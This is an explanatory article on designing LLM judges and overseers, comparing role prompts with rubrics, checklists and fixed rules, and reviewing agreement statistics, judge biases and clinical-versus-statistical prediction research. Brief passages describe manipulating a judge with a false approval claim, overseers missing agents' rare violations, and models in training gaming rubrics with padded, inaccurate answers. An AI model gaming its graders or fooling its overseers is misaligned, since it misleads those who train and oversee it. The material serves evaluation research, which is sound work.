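# Persona prompts versus rubrics, checklists and fixed rules for AI graders and overseers

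## Roles, rubrics, checklists and fixed rules, and how graders are tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade answers as well as write them. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. Its designer writes a prompt and attaches the work to be graded, usually another model's answer, and the judge returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two pieces of work. Judges spread because expert graders are slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures are poor, mostly counting how many words a text shares with a reference text.

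*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines an evaluation as the output a model generates from the work being judged, x, combined with a context, C. The context is mostly the prompt, which designers have written in two different ways. Some prompts assign the judge a role ("you are a strict expert reviewer"). Others give it a procedure, such as applying listed criteria, or answering set questions and combining the answers by a fixed rule. Which kind of instruction makes a better grader is an empirical question.

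### What depends on the verdict

As Yagubyan (2026) notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, judges rank models on public leaderboards and help train new ones. Grading mistakes matter more in training. A reward model is a model whose scores steer another model's training, making high-scoring answers more likely. A mistake on a leaderboard puts one model in the wrong place, but a mistake in a reward model trains another model to produce whatever earned the undeserved score.

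An overseer checks another model's outputs or actions against a standard and flags or blocks some of them. For example, the judges in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) look for moments when a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, oversteps its bounds. An overseer can err by letting violations through or by flagging so much that it disrupts ordinary work. Gu and colleagues group graders, verifiers and reward models under the term "LLM-as-a-judge". The term reasonably describes how they all work, but the consequences of an error differ considerably between uses.

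In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies that used LLM judges on clinical material, including draft medical notes, diagnostic reasoning and answers to patients. They warn that a judge may share the blind spots of the model it grades, and that its errors could affect which systems clinics adopt.

### One reply under four prompts

In an invented case, someone tells a chatbot that they took 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) two hours ago, still have a headache, and want to take more. The chatbot replies that another 1,000 milligrams now is fine, that the limit for one day is 4,000 milligrams, and that a headache lasting several days is a reason to see a doctor. The usual advice for adults is to leave at least four hours between doses, so the reply is friendly and mostly right, but wrong about whether the person can take more now.

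A designer could put this reply before a judge in any of these ways:

| Kind of prompt | What the designer writes | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Rate this reply from 1 to 10." | One number |
| Role instruction | "You are a strict expert pharmacist. Rate this reply from 1 to 10." | One number |
| Rubric | "Score accuracy, safety and completeness from 1 to 5. For safety, 1 means that following the reply could cause harm; 5 means that it could not." | Three numbers |
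| Checklist | "Answer yes or no. Does the reply give a safe gap between doses? The correct daily limit? Advice on when to see a doctor? A warning that cold remedies may also contain paracetamol?" | Four answers, which a few lines of code add up |

The bare request calls for an overall judgment without specifying how heavily the wrong gap between doses should count. The role instruction doesn't specify this either. A strict pharmacist would presumably care about the gap, but the designer is relying on the model to know this and act on it. The rubric names the qualities that matter and describes what earns each score, but the judge still decides how bad "could cause harm" is in this instance. With the checklist, the judge answers only four narrow questions. The correct answers are no, yes, yes and no, and the code reports 2 out of 4.

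A reply that gave the right gap and the right limit but left out the doctor and the cold remedies would also score 2 out of 4, even though it would be much safer. The designer can fix this with a decision rule, a fixed condition that turns findings into a verdict with no further discretion. For example, the rule could fail any reply that gets the gap wrong, whatever else it gets right. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, uses a rule of this kind. A submission passes a given stage only if it satisfies every relevant rubric item, so rating one item differently can change the result for the whole paper.

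Rubrics and their vocabulary came to AI from schools and universities. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide a judgment. A holistic rubric yields a single overall judgment, an analytic one scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic one reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Most people would call the atomic kind a checklist. "Procedure" is a convenient word for rubrics, checklists and decision rules together. Researchers use "persona" for both the part a model plays and a profile of the user it serves, two senses that *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates. Only the first is a role instruction.

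The four prompts involve three separate choices: the judge's attitude, the criteria it applies, and how its findings are combined into a verdict. A role instruction affects attitude and leaves the criteria implicit. A rubric fixes the criteria but may leave open how to combine the findings, while code that adds up the answers fixes the combination. The effect of attitude is the least certain, since "strict" may only raise the judge's threshold, the amount of evidence of quality it demands before passing something, without making it better at telling good work from bad.

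Prompts used in practice usually combine these methods. The judge prompt of MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations from 2023, tells the model to act as an impartial judge and lists factors to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, uses a prompt that opens with "You are an expert US physician" and asks for scores from 0 to 5 on five criteria. It then asks for a ranking by overall clinical judgment that need not follow the scores, so the model decides how much the scores count. If such a judge does well, the result alone doesn't show how much the role and the rubric each contributed.

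### What researchers measure

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match a known right answer. It suits arithmetic and computer code, where someone can check the answer. Much of what judges grade has no answer key, so researchers instead measure agreement, which is how closely the judge's verdicts match those of human raters. Papers often confuse the two by calling any departure from the human label an error. But human raters can be careless or divided, so agreement with them is only as reliable as their ratings. Li and colleagues report moderate to strong agreement with experts in many of the medical studies that checked, with large differences between tasks.

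Run-to-run consistency is how often a judge gives the same judgment when its input and settings stay the same. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the output should in theory always be the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge at temperature zero compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times, and its verdict changed between runs on ten of the pairs.

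Yagubyan measured a flip rate, the share of repeated trials that depart from the majority verdict. The rate averaged 13.6% for two small OpenAI judges on 29 pairs of answers at the ordinary temperature setting, and reached 56% on one pair. A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict from 50 trials. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which made the test hard. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some flips may reflect order rather than chance.

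Exam marking can look far steadier. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.99 between single runs when one model marked the same set of handwritten exams four times, and attributes this to its yes-or-no marking criteria. The coefficient is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the scripts rather than noise. A wide spread of ability among the students would also raise it, and a single figure cannot separate the two explanations.

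Consistency in the broad sense includes agreement between different judge models given the same work and prompt. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same verdict on 76% of items.

The last measure, the attack success rate, is the share of manipulated answers that get a better verdict than they deserve. Suppose someone adds a false sentence to the paracetamol reply saying that a pharmacist has approved it. If the same trick turns 30 of 100 deserved fails into passes, the attack success rate is 30%. Some studies count a success when a fail becomes a pass and others when a comparison changes its winner, so rates from different studies can rarely be compared.

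### Correcting agreement for chance

Two graders who mark at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, takes this into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians, A and C, each label the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal.

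| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abnormal** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: normal** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Doctors A and C agree on 6 + 11 = 17 of 20 recordings, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rate. A calls 30% of recordings abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal. They would both say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 and both say "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33 / 0.48, or about 0.69, which means their agreement is about 69% of the way from chance to perfect.

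Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of graders and with missing grades. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from all the graders' labels pooled together. On an ordered scale, it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the 20 recordings, it also comes to 0.69.

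Alpha can also measure how well a judge agrees with itself across repeated runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly available models each judge three times whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3, where 0.8 is the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a label that fits 95% of items. Two graders who each use it at that rate will agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 of items, or about 90.5%, so even an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero.

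Overseers face this problem because violations are rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a Gemini 3 Flash judge reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation, even though the judge and the annotators gave the same label most of the time. A kappa near zero here could mean that the judge can't spot the rare cases, or that there are too few cases to tell. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha.

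Raw agreement percentages can mislead even when no label is rare. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and concluded that "85% agreement" with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably explains only part of the gap. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, and a kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of roughly 71%. The raw figure also leaves out items that people called a tie, so it doesn't penalize judges that handle ties badly.

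### Perfect agreement, wrong verdicts

Agreement statistics, even those corrected for chance, don't measure whether graders are right. If two judges each mark 20 replies about medicines and both simply pass the long ones, they will agree even when those replies are wrong.

| Replies | Number | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and sound | 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Long and unsafe | 6 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
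| Short and sound | 6 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Short and unsafe | 4 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two judges agree on all 20 replies, so the kappa between them is exactly 1, but both are wrong on 12 of the replies. Against the correct verdicts, each judge has an accuracy of 40% and a kappa of −0.2, which is worse than chance.

Real judges are much better than this, but their mistakes do overlap. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human label contradicted it. Some of those cases may be human errors, since a single annotator supplied each label and another person reviewed it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on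 a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The study estimated that the nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

### Order, length and self-preference

Judges' errors coincide partly because judges share some biases. One is position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The standard test presents each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges picked whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Small models accounted for most of this, and several of the stronger judges showed almost no average preference for either position.

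A judge with position bias can still be very consistent. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly yet favored one position by more than ten percentage points over an even split.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Studies disagree about its size. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their judges. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Mikhailov and colleagues compared AI judges with people on the overall quality of the same pairs of answers. The judges favored the longer answer no more often than people did when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 percentage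 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. An effect limited to pairs with very different lengths could easily be missed in a correlation across a whole benchmark. None of these comparisons lengthened an answer while keeping its content fixed, and longer answers often contain more.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own text over that of other models. A model may also rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so a test of self-preference has to account for quality. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with the names removed. They measured bias by comparing the rank each answer got from its own author with its average rank from the seven other judges. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other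 judges also mostly ranked them first, and its bias was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competing answers, but still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

The bias averaged 1.22 places across all eight judges and reached 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so each judge could be compared only with the other seven models. Showing the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so they are probably responding to something in the writing rather than the name.

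## Statistical arguments for and against fixed rules

Some of a judge's errors are random, such as a verdict that changes between runs. Others, such as self-preference, skew verdicts in the same direction every time. The statistical case for fixed rules mainly concerns random errors. Psychologists developed it from the 1950s to the 1970s while studying human experts such as psychiatrists and admissions officers.

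### Combining findings without noise

A decision rule fixes only the last step of grading, so the same findings always produce the same verdict. Without a rule, a judge combining the four answers of the paracetamol checklist may count missing advice about doctors heavily in one reply and lightly in another with the same answers. If the judge has only those four answers to go on, that variation carries no information about quality and makes the verdicts worse on average.

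Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that a fixed rule's weights matter surprisingly little. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and faculty members later rated the students who had enrolled. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.19. Dawes put three numbers from each student's file (entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college) on a common scale and added them up. The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the later faculty ratings. A regression, which picks the weights that best fit past data, reached only 0.38 on new students. The committee's figure rests on just 23 of the 111 students, but equal weights also beat the average human judge in the four other datasets Dawes reviewed.

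Equal weights do well because sums with different weights tend to rank cases similarly. If one formula counts X twice as much as Y and another does the reverse, their totals still correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated. Weights estimated from a small sample also partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. According to Dawes, estimated weights need 15 or 20 observations per variable to beat equal ones.

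The method requires each item to count in the same direction regardless of the other items. Detail in a medical reply doesn't meet this condition, because it helps when the advice is right and makes things worse when the advice is wrong. Someone also has to choose the items, and Dawes thought experts were good at this. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' coded features did.

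Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula could improve on an expert without using any data on outcomes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, then checked both the ratings and the formula against the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was fitted to for 86% of the psychologists. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

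Goldberg also derived the size of the formula's advantage, Δ:

Δ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ measures how well a linear formula reproduces the judge's ratings, Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what the formulas leave unexplained in the judge's ratings and in the truth. The first term is the gain from making the judge consistent, and the second is the loss of any valid insight that a linear formula can't express. With Goldberg's averages, the gain is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and the loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05, so the psychologists' inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than their insight beyond the formula raised it.

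Dawes reports correlations with the truth for all five datasets:

| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Formula fitted to the judge | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

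Equal weights beat the fitted formulas every time, so the formulas probably won because they were consistent, not because they captured the experts' sense of what matters most.

This suggests that rules should help consistent judges less. Goldberg's data support this. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Language models' judgments may contain less noise than people's. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that LLM judges were more self-consistent than human experts in a matched design. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), six cheap models marked essays at temperature zero, and their scores had a reproducibility of 0.90 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. A rule would help more on close calls such as Yagubyan's pairs.

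*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of Goldberg's regression to LLM judges. A judge's own scores on the separate criteria explained between 10% (DeepSeek-R1-32B) and 74% (GPT-4o mini) of the variation in its overall verdicts. The paper treats the rest as implicit bias, but noise or valid insight that the criteria miss would also lower the explained share. Separating these requires a comparison with the right answers, which C provides in Goldberg's equation.

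### Averaging items whose errors overlap

A checklist can also reduce noise in the findings themselves, because errors on separate items partly cancel out. Suppose each of k item scores has an error with variance s², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum is k·s² from the items themselves plus k(k − 1)·r·s² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

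s²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With s² = 1 and ten items:

| Correlation between errors (r) | Error variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 1.4 |

The variance never falls below r·s², however many items the designer adds. At r = 0.7, ten questions give little more precision than one. The formula measures improvement over a single item, so it doesn't show that a checklist beats an overall judgment, which may already draw on many features of the work.

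Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, directly measured r, the average correlation between item errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had built the answers so that the right verdict on every item was certain. The correlation was 0.063, which makes ten items worth about 6.4 independent ones. This is a good result for checklists, but an easy test probably helped, since the answers repeated checklist items word for word and the judge mostly had to spot those sentences. Panels of judges do much worse. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average error correlation of 0.391, and at that level even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

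Items scored together can share errors through a halo effect, in which a general impression of the work influences every score. Sunkavalli's judges scored essays on five competencies. When Sunkavalli used a separate model call for each competency, the median correlation between scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16, after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality. Raw correlations are harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five rubric criteria behaved like two or three underlying factors, but the scores may have moved together because good reports are good in several ways at once.

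Averaging over more questions of the same kind makes a score steadier but doesn't correct errors that all go in the same direction. Zhu's judge, for example, accepted 10.4% of the items missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so its totals were too high by 0.46 items on average.

### Recht's argument that rules win by definition

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that statistical rules beat expert intuition "almost by definition" when the possible outcomes are few, the data is machine-readable, and evaluators judge success by average results. Recht is explaining a finding by the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* began this line of research. Two later meta-analyses broadly support Meehl's finding.

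The proof sorts cases into groups with identical data, x. Let qₓ be the share of a group in which the outcome is 1 rather than 0, and let S(p, y) be the score for predicting p when the outcome is y. Since the cases in a group look the same, they must all get the same prediction, and the group's average score is:

qₓ·S(p, 1) + (1 − qₓ)·S(p, 0)

The best prediction for a case depends only on the scoring function and how often each outcome occurred among cases with the same data. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of metric already determines the best procedure. A statistical rule tries to follow that procedure by basing its predictions on those frequencies.

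Suppose 100 replies about paracetamol have the same four checklist answers, and pharmacists would fail 80 of them. A rule that fails all 100 is right 80% of the time. A judge that sees only the checklist answers and passes 20 of the replies cannot tell which 20 the pharmacists would pass, so on average it is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The argument is sound, but it relies on true rates that are known only in hindsight. Past rates are a good substitute only while new cases resemble old ones. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly become outdated. A rule for grading AI answers could become outdated faster than most, since each new model writes differently.

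More importantly, the proof supports rules derived from counted outcomes, which Recht calls actuarial. A typical rubric, like a tax credit with a fixed income limit, is mechanical but not actuarial, because its author chose the criteria and points without counting outcomes. Dawes's results partly support such rubrics, since crude weights often work nearly as well as the best ones, but the results don't help if the author chose the wrong criteria.

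The proof also assumes that the rule and the expert have the same data. A judge making an overall assessment reads the whole reply, while the rule gets only the answers to four questions. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that formulas consistently outperformed experts when both had the same data. In the exceptions it discusses, the doctors had examined the patients and might have noticed something the formula lacked. The paper proposes adding what the expert noticed to the formula, which for a judge would mean adding a question to the checklist.

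### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory measures a judge's ability to tell good work from bad, called sensitivity (d′), separately from the judge's threshold, called the criterion (c). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies both measures to overseers.

Suppose a judge's impressions of bad answers follow a bell curve centered on 0, and its impressions of good answers follow one centered on 1.5, measured in standard deviations. It passes anything above a fixed mark. Lowering the mark from 0.75 to 0.25 has these effects:

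| | Pass mark 0.75 | Pass mark 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 77% | 89% |
| Bad answers passed | 23% | 40% |
| Accuracy if half the answers are bad | 77% | 75% |
| Accuracy if 5% of the answers are bad | 77% | 88% |

The judge discriminates equally well in both columns, since the curves are still 1.5 apart. A real improvement would move them further apart. With a gap of 2 and the pass mark halfway between the curves, the judge would pass 84% of good answers and 16% of bad ones.

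A role such as "You are a lenient teacher" adds no information about the answer being graded, so it may only change how readily the model passes answers. This could make accuracy misleading. In the last row of the table, where the test set has few bad answers, the lenient role would seem to add 11 points of accuracy while letting through nearly twice as many bad answers. That would be a bad trade for an overseer watching for rare violations.

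Judges' thresholds seem to move easily. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models classify 600 answers as accurate or not. Design choices rarely changed the judges' accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, so a procedure can also shift the threshold. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Sunkavalli found the same pattern with twelve judges marking essays out of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below them, yet their correlations with the human marks were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.53.

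A designer with some human marks can correct a bad threshold, but the correction doesn't make the judge better at telling strong work from weak. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of Sunkavalli's cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Adjusting its scores using 100 essays with human marks cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

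Comparing two prompts at their default thresholds can favor the wrong one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that a judge can look more sensitive at its default threshold and still be worse at every matched threshold. It recommends asking for a graded score, applying the threshold outside the model, and comparing the whole range of trade-offs. The effects of a setting also need to be measured, because one that seems to change only the threshold may change sensitivity too, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found for temperature.

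### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to fixed rules. In his example, a table of past behavior shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays home, while the table still gives a 90% chance that he goes.

The paracetamol checklist has the same weakness. A reply could answer all four questions correctly and then suggest half a bottle of whisky to help with sleep. It would still score 4 out of 4, because nobody thought to include a question about alcohol. A judge giving an overall score would very likely notice the suggestion.

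Meehl answered that when experts claim to spot exceptions to a rule, those exceptions should be counted too. Suppose a rule is right on 90 cases out of 100 and a judge may reverse ten of its verdicts. If the judge picks them at random, it will on average spoil nine correct verdicts and fix one, reducing accuracy to 82%. The judge improves accuracy only if more than half of its reversals are right, even though only a tenth of the rule's verdicts are wrong. Reversals based on a fact as obvious as a broken leg easily meet this standard, but those based on a vague feeling that a case is different may not.

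People who are allowed to override a fixed rule tend to do so too often. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants picked the winner of a baseball award from pairs of candidates. The experimenters told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they followed this rule less often, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested this in only a few settings. Exceptions may also be unfair. Dawes points out that admitting a low-scoring applicant for a special talent means rejecting a higher-scoring one who may have an equal talent that nobody looked for.

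A designer can keep a fixed rule and still allow for broken legs, the unusual cases the rule doesn't anticipate. For example, the checklist could include "Does the reply contain any other dangerous advice?", with an automatic fail for yes. The grader then uses discretion only on that item, and the designer can count how often it is right. This matters most for overseers, since an unforeseen violation may do the most damage. Recht's scoring function could heavily penalize missing such a case, but that doesn't help if the data given to the rule don't record what makes the case unusual.

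### Written criteria as an incomplete target

Besides accidents like the broken leg, fixed rules face another problem when whatever produces the answers is under pressure to score well, as a model in training is. Any written list of criteria leaves something out, and the pressure favors answers that satisfy the list at the expense of what it omits.

Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten topics that a medical answer covers, without checking whether the statements are true. A reader gains one unit of value from each true statement and loses one from each false statement. A model with limited effort to spend could write any of three drafts:

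| Draft | Topics covered (rubric score) | True statements | False statements | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fuller | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Exhaustive | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The score and the value both rise from the cautious draft to the fuller one, so the rubric would look valid to a designer who tested it only on drafts like these. But training that rewards the score would push the model toward the exhaustive draft, which has the highest score and the lowest value. Finding out how often this happens in practice takes experiments on rubric rewards.

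Human graders reduce the problem by filling gaps in the criteria from experience. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that language models do this less. Its LLM judges came closest to the human raters on criteria that described something visible in the text. When the meaning of a score depended on a convention, such as comparing an essay with those of other language learners, the judges all differed from the human raters in the same direction. They may have read the criteria literally, but shared training or a tendency to avoid top scores could also explain the pattern.

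A model in training can game overall judgments too, because a judge with no written criteria still has preferences to exploit. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a test of how LLM judges assess investment reasoning, warns that judges reward length, confident phrasing and text that mimics a rubric, whether or not the reasoning is sound. A rubric's omissions are at least visible, so a designer who notices the false statements in the exhaustive draft can add a criterion for accuracy. But deciding whether a medical statement is true is much harder than checking whether a topic appears, and the improved rubric would be limited by the judge's medical knowledge.

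## Clinical studies of decision rules and clinicians' judgment

Researchers were comparing rules with experts long before anyone had explained why rules might do better. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each prisoner, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists who had the same facts made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996) knew of no earlier comparison when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

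The studies since then seem to contradict each other. Reviews of psychology and hiring mostly find that formulas do better than human judgment, while reviews of medical diagnosis mostly find no clear advantage for either.

### Psychology, hiring and admissions

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical predictions about the same people. The predictions ranged from diagnoses and treatment outcomes to job success and parole violations. A method counted as mechanical if the same data always produced the same prediction, so this included both fitted equations and simple cut-offs on one test. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%.

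In one of these counts, Grove and Meehl called a study a win only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favored the clinicians. The 8 had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the clinicians having more data.

They also argue for using the formula when the two methods tie, because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. This argument has little force for LLM judges, since the model has to read the work either way.

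Extra information seldom helped clinicians outperform the formulas. None of the studies gave the formula more data than the clinician, and most gave the clinician more. In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted students' grades from test scores, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page personal record and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and high school grades did about as well as the counselors for women and better for men. In the pooled data, clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included interviews, and their training and experience made little or no difference.

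Weighted formulas did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well. This doesn't contradict Dawes, who put his variables on a common scale before adding them. In a sum of raw scores, the variable with the widest range dominates the total. A rubric that added a score out of 100 to a score out of 5 would have the same problem.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners overall, and 13% more accurate in the most rigorous set of comparisons. It probably includes many of the same studies as Grove and colleagues' review, so it is only partly independent evidence.

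Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, covered hiring and university admissions. Their 25 samples gave these average correlations with later outcomes:

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
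| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The near-tie in the last row depends heavily on one study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54. The strictest correction for overfitting also removed the formula's advantage on two of the outcomes, without reversing it. The gap for job performance is large, even though the experts knew the jobs and the organizations well.

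With rare exceptions, the experts in these samples had at least the data that the formula used. They lost accuracy when they combined it. Kuncel and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. They also cite research showing that C, the term in Goldberg's equation for valid insight beyond a linear formula, is usually zero or very small.

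### Medical diagnosis

Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, asked the narrower question of whether statistical rules diagnose illness better than clinicians who see the same patients. They found 31 studies of 13 conditions, containing 46 comparisons. They included only studies that tested the rule on different patients from those used to build it.

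Each method could clear a patient, meaning that it classified the patient as free of the disease and so possibly in no need of further tests. Sanders and colleagues compared how many patients each method cleared and what share of the cleared patients turned out to have the disease. Their counts add up to this table:

| | Rule cleared more patients | About the same | Rule cleared fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
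| **Rule missed fewer diagnoses** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **About the same** | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| **Rule missed more diagnoses** | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Missed diagnoses were similar in 36 of the 46 comparisons (78%). The rule did better on one measure without doing worse on the other in 9 comparisons, and the clinicians did so in 16. The two were even in 17, and in the remaining 4 each did better on one measure.

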